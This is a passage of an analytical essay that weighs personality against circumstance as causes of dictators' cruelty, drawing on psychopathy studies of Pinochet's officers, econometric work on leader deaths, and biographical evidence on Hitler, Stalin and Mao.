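| Antisocial conduct, such as delinquency | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Pinochet's men had almost the same average total psychopathy score as ordinary prisoners, but they were more manipulative and callous, and less impulsive and delinquent. Only 7 per cent had a total of 27 or more, compared with 21 per cent of ordinary prisoners, so few were psychopaths in the sense prison psychologists use. But their average score on the manipulation and callousness items combined would be at about the 92nd percentile of North American offenders.

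The average total score rose with rank, from 19.1 for junior ranks to 21.4 for middle ranks and 23.7 for generals and brigadier generals. About 15 per cent of the men did not have the callous and manipulative pattern at all, and they came from the lower ranks. Hare and colleagues suggest that the culture of their organisations explains these men's crimes better than psychopathy does.

The results count against the idea that such officials are usually ordinary men, and they fit Althaus and Baumann's suggestion that cruel but controlled people are the most dangerous. The officers' recruitment also shows how a regime can select such people. The military and police academies rejected applicants with a record of lawbreaking, which would have kept out impulsive people. Manuel Contreras, the head of the secret police, then chose officers with a reputation for ruthlessness. The scores therefore come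 from men picked for a particular kind of work and may be of little use for judging other officials.

Hare and colleagues wanted to assess men who had served the regime without being charged, but the authorities refused. Without that group, nobody can say how much the convicted men differed from their uncharged colleagues. One psychologist scored all three samples, using interviews and files that revealed which sample each man belonged to. A second rater's scores closely matched hers for the 15 convicted men they both assessed, but the second rater worked for the prison service and had the same information.

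The lack of remorse is also hard to interpret. Many of the men called themselves political prisoners or said they had saved Chile from communism. A sincere believer would say that, but so would a callous man looking for an excuse. The interviews took place 26 years after the regime fell, so the scores cannot show whether the men were already callous when they joined or became so through the work.

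### Would another man have done less harm?

The trait view and the circumstantial view disagree about what would have happened under a different ruler. Coolidge and colleagues describe the two sides in the case of the Holocaust. In his 1984 essay "No Hitler, No Holocaust", Milton Himmelfarb argued that it happened because Hitler personally wanted it. Daniel Goldhagen replied in 1996 that centuries of antisemitism had prepared German society for genocide, and that someone else like Hitler could have done the same.

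Goldhagen's argument does not easily explain why the genocide came in the 1940s and not earlier. But even if Himmelfarb was right that Hitler was indispensable to the genocide, Hitler's dark traits were not necessarily to blame. He could have been indispensable because of his beliefs or his skill as an orator.

Historians cannot observe how the 1930s would have gone under a different German chancellor, but economists have found a way to test whether leaders matter in general. Comparing a country before and after a coup or an election is misleading because an economic crisis often causes the change of leader. A fatal heart attack or plane crash usually has nothing to do with the economy, so Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000.

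For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, omitting the year of the death itself. Growth varies anyway, so they had to ask whether the changes were bigger than usual. If σ² is the variance of a country's annual growth and T is the number of years in each average, chance alone gives the difference between the two averages a variance of 2σ²/T. They divided the square of each actual change by that amount and took the average over all the deaths:

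J = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats. In these countries the standard deviation of annual growth was about 6 percentage points, so the autocrats' figure implies that a ruler one standard deviation better than another adds roughly 6 × √(0.62/5), or 2.1, percentage points to growth each year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest for those with no parties or legislature to restrain them. The effect disappeared when Jones and Olken repeated the test with dates five or six years too early.

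China's economy, for example, grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. Across all 57 deaths, however, growth did not systematically rise or fall, so some leaders were better than their successors.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, are more sceptical. They estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Leaders outside democracies were no more likely to have a significant effect than democratic leaders. Both results can be true, because 57 deaths taken together may reveal an effect that is too small or uncertain to detect in most individual cases. Easterly and Pennings also conclude that average growth during a leader's time in office is almost useless for judging that leader, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the figures for Mao.

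Jones and Olken's result makes it harder to argue that dictators are interchangeable, but it is only indirect evidence about cruelty because they measured growth, not repression. They also found no unusual changes in wars or civil wars, though these may be too rare for 57 leaders' deaths to reveal an effect. And one leader may be better for growth than another because he has different beliefs or advisers, even if their personalities are much the same.

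### After Stalin and Mao

Deaths in office are also useful for studying repression, because the regime usually outlives the ruler. If repression falls sharply after the death while the party and the police remain, the ruler himself probably contributed to the earlier repression. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of these cases, compared with 43 per cent after coups, civil wars and other exits. The political science site Good Authority adds that these rulers had held power for 16 years on average, long enough to shape the system they left behind. Kendall-Taylor, in *When Dictators Die*, expects such systems to endure for the same reason.

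The cruelty fell very quickly after Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks the new leaders announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, dropped a fabricated case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors, and forbade the police to torture suspects. They had Lavrenty Beria, the police chief, shot that December, but later losers in the struggle for power survived. Khrushchev gave his defeated rivals minor posts in 1957, and his own colleagues let him retire in 1964.

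Beria, who started several of the reforms, had been one of the most brutal men in Stalin's government, and Khrushchev had helped carry out the purges in Moscow and Ukraine. The reforms are therefore hard to credit to kinder men taking over. Both men did less harm after Stalin's death than they had done under him, which suggests that Stalin mattered a great deal but gives little support to the idea that a regime is only as cruel as the person who leads it.

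Stalin's successors had reasons to reduce terror besides any difference in personality. They had all lived in fear of him, and none of them was yet strong enough to rule alone, so each had an interest in making it less dangerous to lose a power struggle. The camps were also expensive and unproductive. Terror had at times fallen steeply under Stalin himself. Political executions dropped from 680,000 in 1937 and 1938 together to about 2,600 in 1939. His personality cannot have changed that much in a year, so he either felt safer or thought the killing had served its purpose.

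China followed a similar course after Mao died in September 1976. Within a month his successors had arrested four leading radicals, including his widow. Over the next few years they cleared the names of millions of people the party had persecuted. They launched nothing on the scale of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the party and society, in which more than a million people probably died. Deng Xiaoping, who soon became the most powerful of these successors, had himself taken part in Mao's repression, running a campaign in 1957 that branded more than half a million people as "rightists".

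Repression in China fell after Mao, but much of the party elite had suffered in the Cultural Revolution and had its own reasons to want no more of it. Deng's government still executed thousands of people in an anti-crime drive in the 1980s, and in 1989 it sent the army to kill protesters in Beijing. In North Korea, where Kim Il-sung prepared his son to succeed him, the prison camps stayed open after the elder Kim died in 1994.

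### Torture and political parties

If circumstances shape cruelty, the kind of dictatorship should matter as well as the dictator. James Vreeland tested this in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), using 967 yearly ratings of torture in 109 dictatorships. On a five-point scale, torture averaged 3.1 where the law allowed more than one party and 2.8 where it did not.

Dictatorships that allow several parties use more torture than those that don't, which is surprising because multiparty rule looks milder. Vreeland argues that people in such countries have some room to oppose the ruler, who tortures some of those who do. Where nobody dares to resist, the police have fewer people to torture, so on this account a low rate of torture may mean that the population is already terrified.

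The difference is only about 0.3 of a standard deviation, so most of the variation has other causes, which could include the rulers' personalities. Observations from the same country in successive years are not independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The data cover only 1985 to 1996, so they leave out Hitler, Stalin and Mao, whose regimes tortured people on a huge scale without allowing any real opposition party.

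Frantz and colleagues found in 2020 that repression tends to increase as a dictator concentrates power in his own hands. This result is consistent with explanations based on either circumstances or personality, because a ruler without partners has more enemies to fear and nobody to stop him from acting on his worst impulses.

### Separating character from circumstance

Character and circumstance can multiply each other's effects. Suppose an ordinary ruler would execute 100 people when he felt secure and 1,000 when he felt threatened, while a callous ruler would execute 200 and 20,000. Replacing the threatened, callous ruler with an ordinary one would prevent 19,000 deaths, and removing the threat would prevent 19,800. Nearly all of the deaths required both his character and the threat, so there is no meaningful percentage that his character alone caused.

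These explanations predict different patterns of cruelty. A ruler who kills out of fear should kill people who could overthrow him, and stop when the danger passes. A ruler who kills out of ideology should keep killing the people his doctrine condemns even when this weakens his regime, as the German regime did in 1944. If power corrupted a ruler, people who knew him before he took office should remember him as milder. A sadist should be cruel even when it brings him no practical benefit.

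These patterns are hard to check because they depend on how much danger a ruler felt, which outsiders can only guess at. A man may also hide his cruelty until he has power, making it look as if the office created it. The best evidence would be personality ratings of many men made before they took power, together with records of what they did under similar threats, but no such ratings exist for twentieth-century dictators. The remaining evidence consists of accounts of how they treated people before they ruled and of cruelties that brought them no advantage.

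## Hitler and Stalin: what the biographical evidence supports

Hitler disliked paperwork and gave many of his most important orders aloud. His biographers therefore depend heavily on speeches, notes by people who heard him, and memoirs by people with reputations to protect. Stalin read and annotated thousands of documents, many of which became available to historians when the Soviet archives opened in the 1990s. Historians can often prove what Stalin ordered in private, but his marginal notes rarely show what he felt.

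### The wartime profiles of Hitler

In the spring of 1943, William Donovan, head of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), asked Walter Langer for a psychological study of Hitler, in a request reproduced on the history site PHDN. Langer's team gathered more than 11,000 pages of material, according to the CIA's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer*. But in *Adolf Hitler*, Langer called the usable evidence scant and said he had filled the gaps from his clinical experience with similar people.

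Langer filled some large gaps in the evidence with inference. Hitler's school marks fell sharply when he was eleven, around the time his younger brother died. Langer concluded that the boy had wished his brother dead, felt that the wish had killed him, and became afraid to think, although no witness reported the wish or the fear.

The Harvard psychologist Henry Murray completed a second profile of Hitler for the OSS in October 1943, *Analysis of the Personality of Adolph Hitler*. Murray (1943) described a man who had felt weak and humiliated as a boy and spent his life trying to become the opposite. He saw Hitler's brutality as revenge, first for a harsh father's insults and then for Germany's defeat in 1918. He analysed some 3,000 metaphors in *Mein Kampf* for signs of hidden sexual wishes. The psychiatrist Theodore Dorpat (2010), in *An Evaluation of "The Analysis of the Personality of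 Adolph Hitler"*, criticised Murray's report and put more weight on repeated trauma in childhood and in combat.

Langer and Murray agreed on much, but partly because they used the same sources. Both quoted Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi official who had fled abroad and published what he said were his conversations with Hitler. In the 1980s the researcher Wolfgang Hänel concluded that Rauschning had met Hitler only a few times and had invented most of the conversations.

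Both men also forecast how Hitler would end.

| Outcome | Langer | Murray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide | Most plausible | Among the most probable |
| Death in battle | A real possibility | Among the most probable |
| Insanity | Possible, but less so with age | Among the most probable, "to some extent" |
| Assassination | Possible | Possible but not very likely |
| Military revolt | Unlikely | Hard to envisage |
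| Capture by the Allies | Least likely | Perhaps least likely |

Hitler shot himself in his Berlin bunker on 30 April 1945. Langer had predicted suicide as the most likely outcome and Murray had listed it as one possibility, but both expected something more theatrical. Murray imagined Hitler blowing up his mountain refuge with himself inside, or throwing himself off the parapet.

The profiles' forecast of Hitler's suicide is weak evidence for their psychological theories, because he had often threatened to kill himself. On 1 September 1939 he told the Reichstag that he would not survive a defeat. Both profiles were wrong about the army, since in July 1944 a group of officers tried to kill him and take over the government.

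Murray also predicted that Hitler would collapse more often and for longer as defeats accumulated, reasoning that he could attack but had no psychological defences. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, saw him in June 1944, when German forces were failing in the west, in the east and in the air. In *Inside the Third Reich*, Speer (1970) recalled an ageing, sick man who nevertheless had steady nerves and astonishing perseverance.

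Later writers had much better evidence. In *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness* (1973), Fromm called Hitler "necrophilous", meaning attracted to death and destruction for their own sake. The psychiatrist Fritz Redlich studied Hitler's medical history for *Hitler: Diagnosis of a Destructive Prophet* (1998). He found paranoid delusions, especially about Jews, but concluded that most of Hitler's personality functioned more than adequately and that Hitler knew what he was doing.

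Redlich's conclusion is easier to defend than Fromm's. Fromm inferred a love of destruction partly from how much Hitler destroyed, but a man who wanted a racial empire in eastern Europe would have destroyed a great deal even without loving destruction.

### Hitler's vanity and deceit

Good evidence for Hitler's narcissism survives from before he had achieved much. In 1924 he stood trial for a failed attempt to seize power in Munich, and Langer quotes him telling the court that he did not think a minister's post worth striving for and that he intended to be the destroyer of Marxism. In November 1939, according to notes of the meeting, he told his military commanders that he was irreplaceable. He had no crowd to impress then, although he wanted to persuade sceptical generals to attack in the west.

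Speer wrote that by 1944 Hitler was in a sense worshipping himself, and that he took even defeats as a secret promise of victory from Providence. Speer had a motive to stress this faith, because he claimed it had infected everyone around Hitler, including Speer. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin before the war, had no such motive, but Langer quotes his similar view that Hitler seemed logical at first and became more and more convinced of his own infallibility.

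Narcissism is well supported in Hitler's case. The best rival explanation is that years of success and flattery made him grandiose. They probably made him more grandiose, as Henderson's account suggests, but they cannot explain what he said in 1924, when he had just failed.

The clearest evidence of Machiavellianism comes from Hitler himself. On 10 November 1938 he told German journalists in private that circumstances had forced him to talk of almost nothing but peace for years, and that the press now had to prepare the public for force. Six weeks earlier he had promised that the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial demand in Europe. In March 1939 he occupied Prague. Murray thought that even Hitler's rages were partly tactical, and that Hitler could turn them on or off to get his way.

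The evidence for Hitler's Machiavellianism is strong, provided that the word does not imply that he believed in nothing. He manipulated people in the service of aims he held sincerely, and for decades he deceived his own allies and subjects as well as foreign governments. According to Coolidge and colleagues, the historian A. J. P. Taylor regarded Hitler as a fanatic but also as a fairly conventional statesman, at least until 1939. If Taylor was right, Hitler's lies to foreign governments were ordinary diplomacy, but that would not explain his deception of allies and subjects.

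### Callousness and grief

In October 1939 Hitler signed an authorisation for doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. The resulting programme had killed more than 70,000 people in gas chambers by August 1941. In March 1945 he ordered the destruction of the bridges, factories and supplies that Germans would need to survive after losing the war. Both orders were written, so the evidence for them does not depend on anybody's memory. Ideology can explain the first, because Hitler believed that disabled people weakened the race. The second is harder to explain that way, since it sacrificed the people he claimed to be saving.

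Other evidence fits psychopathy less well. Eduard Bloch, the Jewish doctor who treated Hitler's dying mother in 1907, said he had never seen anyone so prostrate with grief as her son. Bloch published this in America in 1941, when praising Hitler could only have harmed him, though he may have felt some gratitude to Hitler for protecting him from the worst of the persecution.

Murray claimed that Hitler suffered anxiety, dejection and nightmares after acts of unusual cruelty, such as the purge of his own stormtroopers in 1934. Murray took this as proof of a repressed conscience and contrasted Hitler with Hermann Göring, whom he considered a healthy brute. Fear of retaliation might equally explain Hitler's distress, and some of the stories about his nightmares came from Rauschning.

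There is good evidence that Hitler was callous. Whether he was a psychopath overall is contested, because he seems to have loved his mother and stayed devoted to a cause for 25 years.

### The film of the hangings

The best-known story of Hitler's sadism concerns the men who tried to kill him on 20 July 1944. The regime arrested about 1,500 people and killed 200 of them, according to *People's Court President Roland Freisler Presides over the Trial* (German History in Documents and Images). The executioners hanged the first eight on 8 August, and a cameraman filmed the hangings. Hitler supposedly had the film shown to him again and again.

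William Shirer reported in *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich* (1960) that Hitler saw the film of the July 20 conspirators' executions. The claim that Hitler watched it repeatedly goes back to an interview Speer gave to *Playboy* in June 1971. TracesOfWar's *Execution of the conspirators of July 20, 1944* compares this claim with Speer's other statements and with those of other witnesses. Speer said he found a pile of photographs on the map table at Hitler's headquarters, and an SS man identified one of the dead as Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben. That evening he saw SS men and civilians go into the cinema for a showing of the film, but he refused to attend.

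Nicolaus von Below, Hitler's air force adjutant, was with him almost constantly and said that Hitler hardly looked at the photographs. Below was on good terms with Speer, whose memoir describes him as a friend and as Speer's liaison with Hitler. But Below may have wanted to protect Hitler's reputation.

Hitler's valet, Heinz Linge, said that films, photographs and transcripts kept Hitler informed about the proceedings, but he may have meant the film of the trial, which still exists, rather than the execution film, which has disappeared. Ian Kershaw, one of Hitler's leading biographers, concluded that the witnesses contradict one another and that nobody has established whether Hitler saw the execution film.

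The photographs on the map table do not settle the question either. Spartacus Educational's *Hermann Fegelein* repeats a claim that Fegelein, an SS officer who investigated the plot, often showed people photographs of the hanged men, so he could have brought them to headquarters without Hitler asking to see them.

Speer also had reasons to make Hitler look monstrous and himself look squeamish. DW's *Albert Speer and the myth of 'the good Nazi'* reports that Paramount Pictures was planning a film of his memoir in 1971. He still publicly denied having known about the murder of the Jews, but that December he admitted in a private letter that he had been present in October 1943 when Himmler told party leaders that all Jews would be killed.

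TracesOfWar also found no good evidence for the piano wire, the meat hooks or the 20-minute deaths that appear in many versions of the story, and the cameraman, Heinz Sasse, said that the men died quickly. Linge did report that Hitler wanted the plotters hanged like slaughtered cattle. This suggests a wish to humiliate them, and perhaps pleasure in revenge, but making a public example of them would also have deterred others.

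Hitler never visited a concentration camp and is said to have kept the curtains of his train closed as he passed through bombed cities. A man who enjoyed watching suffering would probably have taken some of these chances to see it. Historians who rated Hitler on a questionnaire gave him a high score for sadistic personality disorder, but that scale also covers dominating and humiliating people. The story that he repeatedly watched film of the July 1944 plotters' executions is unsupported, and whether he was sadistic in a broader sense is contested.

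### Stalin's image of himself

The political scientist Robert Tucker worked at the American embassy in Moscow during Stalin's last years and began to suspect that the official worship of Stalin met Stalin's own psychological needs. In *Stalin as Revolutionary* (1973) and *Stalin in Power* (1990), he argued that Stalin had formed an idealised picture of himself as a revolutionary genius and Lenin's equal. Old party members remembered a less glorious career. Tucker thought Stalin experienced their memories as betrayal, which helps to explain why he destroyed so many of these members and had the party's history rewritten.

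Tucker traced this need partly to beatings by Stalin's father. His source for the beatings was Joseph Iremashvili, a childhood friend of Stalin's who had become a political opponent and published his memoir in exile in 1932. Stephen Kotkin, in *Stalin: Paradoxes of Power* (2014), disputes that the childhood explains much. Many boys in Stalin's town were beaten, and Stalin also had a devoted mother and helpful patrons. Kotkin thinks the struggle for power, and then holding it, formed Stalin's character.

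The evidence for Stalin's vanity as an adult is mixed. Nikita Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that Stalin had added a sentence praising his own complete lack of vanity to his official biography, but Khrushchev was trying to blame Stalin for crimes in which Khrushchev himself had taken part. Archival drafts show that Stalin also removed praise. In February 1938 he stopped the publication of a book of stories about his childhood and recommended burning it, and that year he cut many references to himself from the new official history of the party.

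In *Stalin: The Court of the Red Tsar* (2003), Simon Sebag Montefiore repeats a story told by Stalin's adopted son. When Stalin's son Vasily traded on the family name, his father told him that neither of them was Stalin, because Stalin was Soviet power, the man in the newspapers and portraits. If the story is true, Stalin saw his personality cult at least partly as a political tool, though it was still immodest to think that he embodied the state. Whether he was narcissistic is contested. It is more likely than not, but the evidence is weaker than for Hitler.

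### Stalin's patience and indifference

Stalin's rise is the best evidence of his Machiavellianism. From 1923 he worked with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky. He then joined Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and in 1928 he turned on Bukharin and adopted much of the economic programme of the men he had just defeated. In July 1928 Bukharin secretly told Kamenev that Stalin changed his theories according to whom he wanted to get rid of. Bukharin had a motive to exaggerate, since he was losing and needed an ally, but the sequence of alliances supports his claim.

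Kotkin offers the strongest rival reading, in which Stalin was a convinced Marxist who changed his tactics but kept his goal. Collectivisation put his whole regime at risk, and a man interested only in power would probably have avoided it. This is a good argument that his beliefs were sincere, but it does not make him less manipulative, so Machiavellianism is still well supported.

In April 1933, the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov gave Stalin a chance to show compassion by writing to him in detail about how officials were torturing starving peasants to find grain. Stalin sent some food and an investigator, but he answered mainly by accusing the peasants of waging a silent war against Soviet power and being quite prepared to leave the workers and the army without bread.

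Earlier evidence comes from a note dated January 1923, in which Lenin called Stalin too rude and asked the party to find a general secretary who was more loyal and considerate. Most historians accept the note as Lenin's, though Kotkin doubts it. Lenin's judgment may also have been affected by his quarrels with Stalin over Georgia and over an insult to Lenin's wife. Even if the description was fair, rudeness alone does not establish psychopathy.

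Stalin rarely acted on impulse and could wait years to destroy a rival. Montefiore describes wartime gifts of money to old school friends, which suggest that some attachments lasted, although the gifts required no sacrifice from him. As with Hitler, his callousness is well supported, but the wider diagnosis of psychopathy is contested. His behavior resembles the controlled pattern that Hare and colleagues found in Pinochet's officers.

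### Lists, beatings and old comrades

In 1937 and 1938 Stalin signed more than 350 lists containing some 40,000 names, most of them marked for execution. On a single day he and Vyacheslav Molotov, his closest colleague, approved more than 3,000 death sentences. He treated the lists as office work, usually signing them and sometimes changing an individual sentence. The lists are excellent evidence of callousness and of calculation or suspicion, but almost nothing in them suggests pleasure.

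Stalin's orders to beat prisoners are more personal. He wrote "beat, beat" beside one name on a list. In another note he told Nikolai Yezhov, the police chief, to have Józef Unszlicht, an old Bolshevik, beaten for not naming Polish agents. In January 1939 he reminded regional officials by telegram that the party had since 1937 permitted physical pressure, as an exception, against enemies who refused to talk. He argued that capitalist police forces tortured communists and that the Soviet police did not have to be more humane.

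These orders were meant to obtain names and confessions. Most of the confessions were false. If Stalin believed them, suspicion explains the beatings, and if he did not, he wanted them for trials and further arrests. The notes sound angry, but they give a reason for the beatings, which someone who enjoyed the pain itself would not have needed.

Stalin's treatment of people he knew well gives more support to the charge of sadism. He kept Alexander Poskrebyshev as his private secretary after the police had arrested and shot Poskrebyshev's wife. Soon after they arrested Molotov's wife in 1949, Stalin removed Molotov as foreign minister but kept him as a deputy premier. Khrushchev recalled late dinners at which Stalin made his colleagues drink too much and made Khrushchev perform a Ukrainian dance. These humiliations may have amused Stalin, but they also tested loyalty and reminded powerful men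 that they depended on him.

Two stories about Stalin, if true, would be direct evidence that he took pleasure in cruelty. In 1923 he supposedly told Kamenev and Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the secret police, that nothing was sweeter than to choose a victim, take revenge and go to bed. Trotsky published this story and gave Kamenev as his source; Stalin had defeated both men. In the other story, set at a banquet in December 1936, Karl Pauker, the head of Stalin's bodyguard, imitated Zinoviev begging for his life on the way to execution. Stalin reportedly laughed until he signalled to Pauker to stop.

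The Pauker story comes from Alexander Orlov, a Soviet intelligence officer who fled to the West and published a book about Stalin's crimes in 1953. Orlov was in Spain in December 1936, so he could only have heard about the banquet from others. Like Speer's story about the film, this is a vivid account by someone who was not there, published in a book that benefited from including it.

In 1973 Fromm described Stalin as a clinical case of non-sexual sadism, citing Stalin's habit of reassuring people shortly before their arrest. He did not think Hitler was primarily a sadist. Fromm defined sadism as a passion for absolute control over another living being, and the evidence that Stalin fits this definition is very strong. The evidence that Stalin took pleasure in others' suffering is contested, though reports that he deliberately humiliated people make this form of sadism more plausible for him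 than for Hitler.

### Suspicion and the limits of a shared label

None of the four traits easily explains Stalin's treatment of Sergei Kavtaradze, an old Georgian comrade. The police arrested Kavtaradze in the 1930s over an alleged plot to kill Stalin. Stalin later had him released, entertained him and gave him a post in the foreign ministry. According to Montefiore, when they met again Stalin still accused Kavtaradze of having wanted to kill him. A calculating ruler who knew the plot was fictitious would have had no reason to say this. It may have been a cruel joke, but it seems more likely that Stalin half believed the charge.

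Raymond Birt (1993), in *Personality and Foreign Policy*, argued that Stalin had a paranoid personality, in which grandiosity and fear of attack reinforced each other. He applied this argument to Stalin's dealings with Hitler. In June 1941 a Soviet agent in the German air ministry warned that an invasion was imminent. Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the source a disinformer. He distrusted his own spies more than he distrusted Hitler, and he suspected that Britain wanted to draw him into a war.

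Kotkin again puts more weight on circumstances, describing the paranoia as partly structural because the Bolsheviks ruled a mostly peasant country surrounded by capitalist states and their doctrine led them to expect attack. This explains why Soviet leaders in general saw conspiracies better than it explains why Stalin, at 73, let the police arrest his own doctor, Vladimir Vinogradov, who had advised him to rest. After Stalin's death, security officials said that he had ordered them to beat the arrested doctors. They had reason to shift the blame to him, but the arrests themselves are certain, and they deprived him of experienced physicians a few months before his fatal stroke.

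Hitler made a mistake in 1944 that resembles Stalin's in 1941. According to Speer, on the day of the Normandy landings Hitler insisted that a report which had correctly predicted the place and time must be a trick to lure his divisions away from the real invasion. His suspicion was more excusable than Stalin's, since the Allies were running an elaborate deception to make him expect a landing near Calais, and the German navy also thought Normandy unsuitable.

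The two men differed much more in how they treated their followers. Khrushchev reported that the party elected 139 members and candidates to its Central Committee in 1934, and that the police arrested and shot 98 of them, mostly in 1937 and 1938. Hitler had dozens of stormtroopers and other opponents killed in 1934, but he kept Göring, Himmler and Joseph Goebbels in high office until the last days of the war. His paranoia focused mainly on the Jews, whom he imagined as a single worldwide enemy, while Stalin could suspect anyone, including people who had served him for decades.

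Glad called both Hitler and Stalin malignant narcissists, but the shared label hides a difference in how they treated old comrades, who were usually safe with Hitler but might be shot by Stalin. The two men would also have rather similar profiles on the four dark traits, which leave out paranoia. According to Coolidge and colleagues, the psychologist Mayer proposed a "dangerous leader disorder" in 1993 and found that Hitler, Stalin and Saddam met far more of its criteria than Churchill, Eisenhower and the elder George Bush. But the criteria included killing rivals, running a secret police and condoning torture, so the result mostly restates what these rulers did.

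## Mao and Kim Il-sung: what the biographical evidence supports

Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, emigrated to the United States and in 1994 published *The Private Life of Chairman Mao*, which contains more intimate detail than historians have for almost any other dictator. Verdicts on Mao often depend on whether Li told the truth. Nobody has written a comparable account of Kim Il-sung, and his successors still control most of the records about him, so there is sometimes too little evidence to reach any verdict on him.

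### Mao's doctor as a witness

Li said he filled forty volumes with notes between 1954 and 1966. He burned them when Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, began ransacking the homes of people who worked for Mao. According to *Unmasking the Monster*, Jonathan Mirsky's review on ChinaFile, Li began rewriting the notes from memory in 1977. His book nevertheless quotes long conversations word for word.

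*Mao's Doctor Knew Too Much* (Jenne, 2026) describes further problems with Li's memoir. The editor, Anne Thurston, received a fragmentary manuscript and spent two years arranging it into a story. The translator, Tai Hung-chao, suggested that the publisher had pressed for juicier material. After publication, one of Mao's secretaries, his nurse and another member of his medical staff signed a statement saying that Li had lied or misremembered. They said he became Mao's doctor in 1957, not 1954, in which case he was not there for some of the events he describes. But their rebuttal appeared in Chinese state media, which would never have printed a defence of Li.

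The political scientist Frederick Teiwes, in *Still Pursuing the Historical Mao*, calls Li's account unreliable. Jenne reports that Teiwes found only one new piece of political information in Li's book, because the rest matched the known record. This agreement only weakly supports Li, since he could have taken the political material from published sources. Jenne trusts Li more on Mao's body, which he could observe himself as Mao's doctor, than on politics, and that is sensible. But Li's most important claims about Mao's character concern Mao's feelings, and Li is the only witness for many of them.

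### Mao's vanity

In *Mao Tse-tung: The Man in the Leader* (1976), the political scientist Lucian Pye traced Mao's ambivalence to the age of two, when a brother was born and Mao lost his mother's undivided attention. A critic in Kirkus Reviews' *Mao Tse-tung* thought any attempt to map Mao's psyche would end in guesswork. The criticism is fair, because nobody recorded how the two-year-old Mao reacted to his brother.

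Pye was more convincing about Mao's adult life. He noticed that Mao kept forming close ties with colleagues and then breaking them, first with his superiors and later with subordinates who might succeed him. Pye called Mao "a narcissist with a borderline personality", a phrase the historian Lucien Bianco quotes in *Dictators*, a chapter comparing Mao with Stalin. "Borderline" here refers to a condition marked by unstable relationships and self-image. Fear could also explain the broken ties, since a dictator's deputy is often best placed to replace him.

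The historian Michael Sheng went further in a 2001 book chapter, "Mao Zedong's Narcissistic Personality Disorder and China's Road to Disaster". He argued that Mao had the full disorder and that it contributed to his worst policies.

The best evidence for a link between Mao's vanity and his policies comes from a party meeting at Lushan in the summer of 1959. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had written Mao a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao had been moderating the campaign since late 1958, but he took the letter as a personal attack. He threatened to lead part of the army in revolt if his colleagues did not support him, then dismissed Peng and relaunched the campaign. Bianco estimates that two-thirds of the people who died in the famine would have lived if Mao had not relaunched it. Historians can establish all of this without relying on Li.

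Teiwes prefers to call Mao's failing hubris. By 1957 Mao had led the party for nearly two decades with almost unbroken success. Then his Hundred Flowers campaign, which invited the public to criticise the party, produced far more criticism than he wanted. He could not accept that he had miscalculated, so he blamed his colleagues' moderate economic policies, which he had approved himself, and turned to the Great Leap as a new project that would prove his brilliance. When that failed too, he again looked for someone to blame, and Teiwes thinks the Cultural Revolution was the result.

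On this reading, success caused much of the damage. Before 1957 Mao had delegated the economy to others, and in 1956 he had let Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, slow the pace of growth. But there are also earlier signs of grandiosity. As a student in 1917 and 1918, Mao wrote notes on a German ethics textbook. In a passage that Ian Buruma quotes in The New York Review of Books, he described a "truly great person" whose inner force sweeps away all restraints. Many ambitious students have written such things, so the notes are much weaker evidence than his conduct at Lushan.

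Mao's cult of personality is ambiguous evidence about his character. He told the American journalist Edgar Snow in 1965 that Khrushchev had probably fallen from power because he had no cult, which suggests that Mao saw his own as protection, though he may also have enjoyed it.

There is good evidence that Mao was narcissistic. Whether he had a disorder is contested, because the evidence comes mostly from his last twenty years, and for long periods before that he was a patient and effective leader.

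### Mao's treatment of rivals

In 1930 Mao led a communist base in the southern province of Jiangxi, where many local communists resented him. He ordered a hunt for the "AB Corps", a secret anti-communist group that had supposedly infiltrated the party. Interrogators tortured suspects until they confessed and named others. Buruma writes that nobody ever proved the group existed, and that the hunt helped Mao discredit his rivals. According to Bianco, the purge killed about a tenth of the Red Army's soldiers and officers and perhaps a quarter of its political officials before it ended in 1932, although Mao was not in charge throughout.

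Mao used subtler methods against Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state and his designated successor. When students began to rebel in 1966, Liu asked Mao for orders and received no reply, so he sent teams of officials to the campuses, as the party usually did. He also travelled to Hangzhou to beg Mao to return to Beijing and settle the matter, but Mao left it to him. In July Mao came back without telling Liu, and within days he accused the teams of sabotaging a great revolution. Liu offered to resign. According to Bianco, Mao refused because the Cultural Revolution needed an enemy who was still in office.

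The Hundred Flowers campaign is a more famous but less certain example of Mao's deceit. In *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005), Jung Chang and Jon Halliday describe it as a trick to make critics expose themselves, and Mao later claimed to have set a trap. Teiwes instead thinks that Mao misjudged how people would respond. If so, the deceit was Mao's later claim that he had planned the outcome.

Mao may have sincerely believed, as Bianco thinks, that Liu was betraying the revolution. But the Mao biographer Ross Terrill concluded in *Mao in History*, published in The National Interest, that Mao did not believe much of what he proclaimed in public. Whatever Mao believed, he let Liu walk into a trap and invented or exploited false charges against other communists, so Machiavellianism is well supported.

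### Indifference to the famine

Li described sitting beside Mao at a circus in Shanghai when a child acrobat fell and was badly hurt. The crowd was horrified, but Mao went on talking and laughing, and as far as Li knew he never asked what happened to the child. Li also wrote that Mao refused treatment for a venereal infection that he was passing to young women, saying that it was not hurting him. These stories would be strong evidence of callousness, since neither fear nor ideology could explain such behaviour, but no one else has confirmed them.

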